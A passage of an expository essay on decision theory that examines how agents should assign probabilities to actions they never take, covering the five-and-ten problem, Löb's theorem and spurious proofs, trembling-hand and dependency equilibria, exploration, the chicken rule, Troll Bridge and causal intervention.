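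Kalai and Lehrer prove a limit on how much false beliefs can distort a repeated game. If all players observe every move, behaviour in a subjective equilibrium is close to that of some Nash equilibrium. But a player can still do badly in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that each year Ann could start a rival ferry. If she did, she and the ferryman would each earn 2 if he accepted the competition and lose 1 if he started a price war. She expects a price war, so she stays out and earns nothing, while he earns 4. He loses nothing by planning a price war as long as she stays out, so the same behaviour would occur in a Nash equilibrium in which he does plan one. Even if he would in fact accept the competition, she never finds out because she never enters.

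The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues can get stuck in the same way, since their equilibrium concept is partly modelled on Kalai and Lehrer's. Suppose two copies of one agent have always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that if it cooperated, the other would still defect. Each therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1/4 from defecting. If the copies are exact, the other would cooperate too, and both would get 3/4. But their history of mutual defection contains no evidence of this.

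### Proving that the better act is worse

Replacing probabilities with proofs doesn't remove the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of a sentence of this form:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y."

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent gets whichever bill it takes, and it knows both its own code and the world's. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof in favour of the $5 and so to take the $10.

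This happens partly because, in ordinary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent does not take the $10, "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million" are both true.

The rest is due to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that, for any sentence P, if a system of mathematics can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that proved such a statement for every P would therefore prove false sentences too. A consistent system can prove the statement only when it can already prove P, which is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove it for every P.

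Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search will find a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Hence if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the code of the agent and the world, so the agent's system of mathematics can prove it.
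4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent can also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10, which doesn't contradict P. Together the two statements imply that the agent will not take the $10, which is correct. Further thought cannot help, since the proof contains no error for the agent to discover.

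Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, while a real program must stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for systems with limited memory and speed, so the circular reasoning can arise in them too. Critch also shows that programs able to write proofs about each other can use such reasoning to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

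The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what each act leads to and then take the act with the better proven outcome. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof that it gets whichever bill it takes is very short. But if we replace the world's program with a complicated one that provably does the same thing, that proof has to work through the complications. A spurious proof can skip them and stay about as short as before, so the agent finds it first, and its choice depends on the order of the search instead of the value of the bills.

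Making the agent unsure of its situation does not help much either. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same spurious proof about that case.

Forbidding the agent to use statements about acts it won't take would go too far. An agent that correctly takes the $10 should still be able to work out that it would have got $5 by taking the other bill. A commenter on the post observed that we want the agent to find some of these conditionals, and that the hard part is defining which.

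## Ways to define the missing conditional probabilities

An hour ago, Ann's chance of being late if she took the ferry was 1/2. Now that she is certain to take the bridge, the ratio formula gives 0/0 for that chance. The simplest way for her to keep the 1/2 is to stop deriving it from a ratio.

### Starting from conditional probabilities

In the 1950s Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each developed systems in which conditional probabilities come first. P(A | B) is then a basic quantity with its own rules:

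- For each permitted condition B, the numbers P(A | B) obey the ordinary laws of probability, and P(B | B) = 1.
- P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

If C is certain, the second rule becomes P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). This gives the usual ratio, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), whenever P(B) is positive. If P(B) is zero, the rule reduces to 0 = 0 for any value of P(A | B), so Ann may keep her 1/2.

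Hájek favours this approach and treats the ratio formula as a constraint on conditional probabilities, not a definition of them. He adds that philosophers like Levi and Spohn, who deny that Ann has a probability for her own choice, still need probabilities for what follows each option. They can't get these from the ratio formula, because it divides by the probability of her choice, which they say doesn't exist.

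Popper's and Rényi's systems allow probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, but don't determine their values. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain to take the $5 can assign a probability of either 1 or 0 to getting $10 given that it takes the $10, without breaking the rules. If a program can deduce from its code that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 contradicts what it knows. In Popper's system, everything has probability 1 given a contradiction, including getting $10 and getting nothing. Rényi's system doesn't allow conditioning on a contradiction.

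### Infinitesimals and reserve beliefs

Ann could also avoid zero probabilities by using *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s how to calculate with them consistently. If Ann assigns an infinitesimal probability δ to taking the ferry, and δ/2 to taking the ferry and being late, then her probability of being late given that she takes the ferry is the ratio of the two, 1/2.

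In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed a theory of choice that uses *lexicographic probabilities*, which are ordered lists of ordinary probability functions. Ann ranks her options by the first function and uses the second only to break ties. To condition on taking the ferry, she uses the first function on the list that gives it a positive probability. Her beliefs of an hour ago could serve as the second function, and they give a conditional probability of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* examines how such lists relate to infinitesimals and to conditional probabilities.

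Infinitesimals can remove the bad solution of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent takes the $10 with probability at least δ, where δ is infinitesimal. It always gets the bill it takes, so its probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is δ/δ = 1. It therefore prefers the $10.

However, whether infinitesimals rule out the bad solution depends on where they come from. Let a be the probability that the agent takes the $10, and suppose it calculates the conditional probability as a/(a + δ), where δ is infinitesimal, as if it had started with a tiny amount of evidence that the bill is worthless. For every ordinary positive a, the result is infinitesimally close to 1. But if a is zero, the result is zero, so the agent takes the $5 and the bad solution is consistent again. Kakutani's theorem allows both solutions, and adding infinitesimals leaves only one of them if we also specify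 how the agent's beliefs behave on the infinitesimal scale.

Another difficulty, Hájek notes, is that someone who learns a fact by Bayes's rule gives it probability 1, so its negation gets probability zero rather than an infinitesimal. To avoid such zeros, Ann could never learn anything for certain. Hájek remarks that an all-knowing God would count as irrational by this standard.

### Small mistakes in games

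Game theorists usually obtain the missing values from ordinary positive probabilities that shrink towards zero. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed that players should allow for *trembles*, small probabilities of taking an unintended action. He called a Nash equilibrium *perfect* if it is the limit of a sequence of strategies that give every action a positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies at every step of the sequence.

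Assuming that players sometimes make mistakes removes some equilibria that rest on untested beliefs. Ann stayed out of the ferry business because she expected a price war, and the ferryman lost nothing by planning one as long as she stayed out. Suppose that she enters by mistake with probability ε. If she enters, the ferryman loses 1 by fighting and earns 2 by accepting the competition, so planning a price war costs him 3ε on average. However small ε is, he should plan to accept, so Ann should enter.

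David Kreps and Robert Wilson extended the idea in 1982 with *sequential equilibrium*, which specifies the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Players must act optimally given their beliefs at every point in the game, even points that play never reaches. Their beliefs at those points must be the limit of the beliefs Bayes's rule gives when every player has a small chance of making any available move by mistake, as that chance shrinks to zero.

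But the limit can depend on how the trembles shrink, so different beliefs can satisfy the definition. Suppose the ferryman sees that Ann has entered but not whether she bought a small boat or a large one. If the two mistakes are equally likely, he gives each size a probability of 1/2. If she buys a small boat with probability ε and a large one with probability ε², his probability of a large boat is ε/(1 + ε), which shrinks to zero as ε does.

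In Hájek's example, someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random. Given that the point lies exactly on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2, but the equator has no area, so the ratio of probabilities is 0/0. Conditioning on narrower and narrower bands around the equator gives 1/2 if each band has an even width, but about 2/3 if each is twice as wide in the west as in the east, although both kinds of band shrink to the same line.

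### A copy that may make the same mistake

The choice of trembles can reverse a decision. Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that each cooperates except for defecting by mistake one time in a hundred.

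| How the mistakes happen | Both cooperate | Only one defects | Both defect | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Independently | 0.9801 | 0.0198 | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 2.98 |

As the mistakes become rarer, the value of cooperating approaches 2 in both cases. The value of defecting stays at 1 if the mistakes are perfectly correlated and approaches 3 if they are independent. Mutual cooperation has probability 1 in both limits, but the better choice is to cooperate in the correlated case and to defect in the independent case. An agent that always cooperates will never get evidence about which limit is right.

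In the definitions of Selten and of Kreps and Wilson, players tremble independently, so each copy should defect. Spohn wanted to explain how cooperation could be rational, and in 2003 he introduced *dependency equilibria*, which allow the players' actions to be correlated. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all players' actions in which every action a player takes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff for that player, conditional on the player taking it.

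For example, suppose both copies cooperate with probability 0.72, both defect with probability 0.12, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.08. Given that a player cooperates, its expected payoff is 2 × 0.72/0.80 = 1.8. Given that it defects, its expected payoff is (3 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.12)/0.20, which is also 1.8. This is a dependency equilibrium, although causal decision theory recommends defecting.

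If an action has probability zero, Spohn defines the probabilities conditional on it by taking the limit of distributions that give every combination of actions a positive probability. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) shows that under this definition, every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two actions each is also a dependency equilibrium. This fails under a slightly stricter treatment of the zero cases. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions, so specialists have not settled how to treat actions with probability zero.

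There are also many dependency equilibria. In a typical game they form a high-dimensional set, while the Nash equilibria are isolated points, according to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025). In the prisoner's dilemma above, symmetric dependency equilibria exist for every expected payoff from 1 to 2. Spohn wrote that computing dependency equilibria "seems to be a messy business", as quoted in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022).

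### Where the correlation comes from

Meulemans and colleagues use similar limits for agents that learn. An agent's model has a *grain of uncertainty* if it gives positive probability to every possible history of actions and observations. Including one hypothesis under which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. The ratio formula then works for every action.

The grain can disappear in the limit, however, as the agent becomes certain of its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues then use a *conditional completion*:

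1. Take a sequence of models that each have a grain of uncertainty and that converge to the agent's final model.
2. For each history and action, define the probability of the next observation as the limit of the conditional probabilities in those models, choosing a sequence for which this limit exists.

Both kinds of mistake in the table give a valid completion of the belief that everybody cooperates. To choose between them, Meulemans and colleagues mix the true distribution ν with a second distribution q that gives everything a positive probability:

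(1 − ε)ν + εq.

As ε shrinks to zero, the conditional probabilities come from ν wherever ν defines them and from q everywhere else. The distribution q describes how the agents might be related, perhaps because they share genes or were trained against copies of themselves. All agents then use the same conditional probabilities for untaken actions, but someone has to specify q.

Experience can do part of this work if the agent starts with a suitable prior. In another of their examples, two copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are copies. Each gives probability α to the other being identical. Otherwise, it thinks, the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a strategy would defect for the first k rounds against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, each gives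 the other a probability of

α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

of being identical, and it cooperates once this is above 1/2. Suppose α is 0.15 and mₖ halves in each of the first three rounds. The probability then rises from 0.15 to 0.26, 0.41 and 0.59, so both defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is too small, they defect forever. Even mutual defection is evidence of a link between their choices here, but only because each agent considered such a link possible from the start.

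### Trying every action

An agent can also make the probabilities positive by actually taking every action occasionally. Suppose it ignores its plan with probability ε and tosses a coin to choose between the two bills. Every time it takes the $10 bill, it gets $10, which soon refutes the belief that the bill is worthless. The decision markets described earlier used random choices in the same way.

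If ε is 1%, the agent takes the wrong bill once in 200 rounds and loses 2.5 cents a round on average. Other experiments can do more harm. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, observes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He would rather let the agent experiment only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the loss. That is safer, but Ann would still ignore the better slot machine if she thought it had only a 5% chance of paying.

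Exploratory actions may also have different results from deliberate ones. Suppose the two copies normally cooperate and each explores with its own random number generator. When one defects at random, the other almost always cooperates, so the recorded average payoff for defecting is nearly 3. If the agent defects deliberately because of this record, its copy will too, and both will get about 1. If they shared a random number generator, they would explore together, and the recorded payoff for defecting would be 1. The record therefore depends on how the random number generators are connected, but the agent wanted to know what would follow a deliberate choice.

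### A troll that punishes bad reasons

The *chicken rule* is a deterministic substitute for exploration in agents that reason by proof. An agent that follows it immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would take the $10 as soon as it proved that it wouldn't. If its logic is consistent, it can never find such a proof, and so it can never find the spurious proof that taking the $10 brings nothing. Agents that use probabilities can follow a similar rule by taking any action whose probability is zero.

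Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem where this rule fails. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it doesn't cross. If it crosses only because of the chicken rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent gives probability 1 to everything it can prove, and it doesn't cross if the two options look equally good. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

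1. Suppose Q is provable. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. Crossing did not look better, so the agent must have given crossing probability zero and followed the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10, as Q states.
4. The agent's own system of mathematics can prove that if Q is provable, then Q is true. By Löb's theorem it can also prove Q.

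The agent therefore doesn't cross, because it is certain that the troll would blow up the bridge if it did. It would make the same choice even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point, and no matter how confident it was that its logic is consistent. But if it had crossed because crossing looked better, the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings, since step 2 then has two possible explanations and both lead to an explosion. An agent that learns like a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and stop. A simple learner that doesn't reason about proofs will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic. If it starts out pessimistic, every exploratory crossing reinforces its pessimism. Demski finds that reaction reasonable because each of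 those crossings does end in an explosion.

A commenter defended the proof-using agent too. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and such a proof would show that its logic was inconsistent, so staying away seems sensible. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player who considers a move has to work out what would follow from it without assuming that only an insane player would make it. Otherwise the player may reject the move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player always rejects it. I find this reply convincing as a criticism of the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't provide a replacement for the chicken rule. Dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are a much more common problem than trolls.

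### Intervening instead of conditioning

Causal decision theory avoids the ratio by considering the effects of interventions instead of conditioning. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. We find the probability that somebody has a suntan *given* a high level of vitamin D by looking at people who already have high levels, many of whom will be tanned because sunlight causes both. We find the effect of an *intervention* by giving people vitamin D and seeing whether they tan, which they probably won't.

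To evaluate an action this way, the agent imagines setting the action from outside and changes only what the action would cause. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as updating beliefs on what the agent observes but not on what it does. The calculation never divides by the probability of the action, so an agent that is certain to take the $5 can still work out that taking the other bill would get it $10.

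Intervention also helps the agent that takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When that agent conditioned on taking the $10, damage became certain, so it valued the action at −$40. Under an intervention, the chance of damage stays at perhaps one in a million, so the agent values taking the $10 at almost exactly $10.

To use interventions, the agent needs to know what causes what. Records of past choices show which events go together, but the agent needs experiments or a causal model to know what would happen if it acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on conditioning partly because current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. A program that knows its own code has a stranger problem, because it has to imagine a fixed calculation giving a different result while the rest of mathematics stays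 the same.

Demski considers a permissive answer in which almost any beliefs about untaken actions are rational, as long as the agent is right about the action it takes. Such an agent can cross the troll's bridge, because a proof of Q no longer forces it to expect a bad result from crossing. But it can also keep taking the $5 forever because it believes that taking the $10 would bring nothing.

Causal decision theory also ignores correlations that matter, such as the one between an agent and its copy. Demski describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which experience doesn't correct this kind of reasoning. The agent gets a closed box and may also take a visible $1. The box contains $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the $1, and is empty otherwise. An agent that leaves the $1 finds $10 in the box and concludes that it could have had $11. An agent that takes the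 $1 finds the box empty and concludes that it would have got nothing by leaving the $1. Neither result contradicts the agent's causal model, even though no agent ever gets $11.

An agent can come to cooperate because of a false causal model. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't know the structure of the game and comes to believe that its environment copies its actions. It cooperates because it thinks this will make the other player cooperate.

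Demski argues that an agent whose expectations under intervention differ from its conditional expectations will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He therefore wants a theory in which the two agree in real situations but can differ inside a hypothetical argument like the one about the troll. This would keep the useful correlations and still block the proof of Q, but he says he has not yet constructed such a theory.

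### The five repairs and the $10 bill

The right choice in the five-and-ten problem is obviously the $10, so the problem is a fair test of whether each way of defining the missing conditional probabilities keeps the agent from always taking the $5.

| Repair | Can the agent still always take the $5? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability as a basic quantity | Yes | A correct belief about the $10, which the rules don't require |
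| Infinitesimal or lexicographic probabilities | Yes | Correct infinitesimal or reserve beliefs about the $10 |
| Limits of trembles | Yes, if any sequence of models is allowed | Trembles that change the action but not what each bill pays |
| Exploration | No | Exploratory choices themselves, which show what the $10 pays |
| Intervention | Yes, if its causal model is wrong | A correct model of what taking the $10 causes |

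Exploration is the only method that works for an agent that starts with a false belief about the $10 and has nobody to correct it. With correct information, the other methods give the same answer as exploration, because the bill is worth $10 whether the agent takes it deliberately, by mistake or at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy may respond differently in each of these cases, so the methods can give different answers even when every probability they use is accurate.
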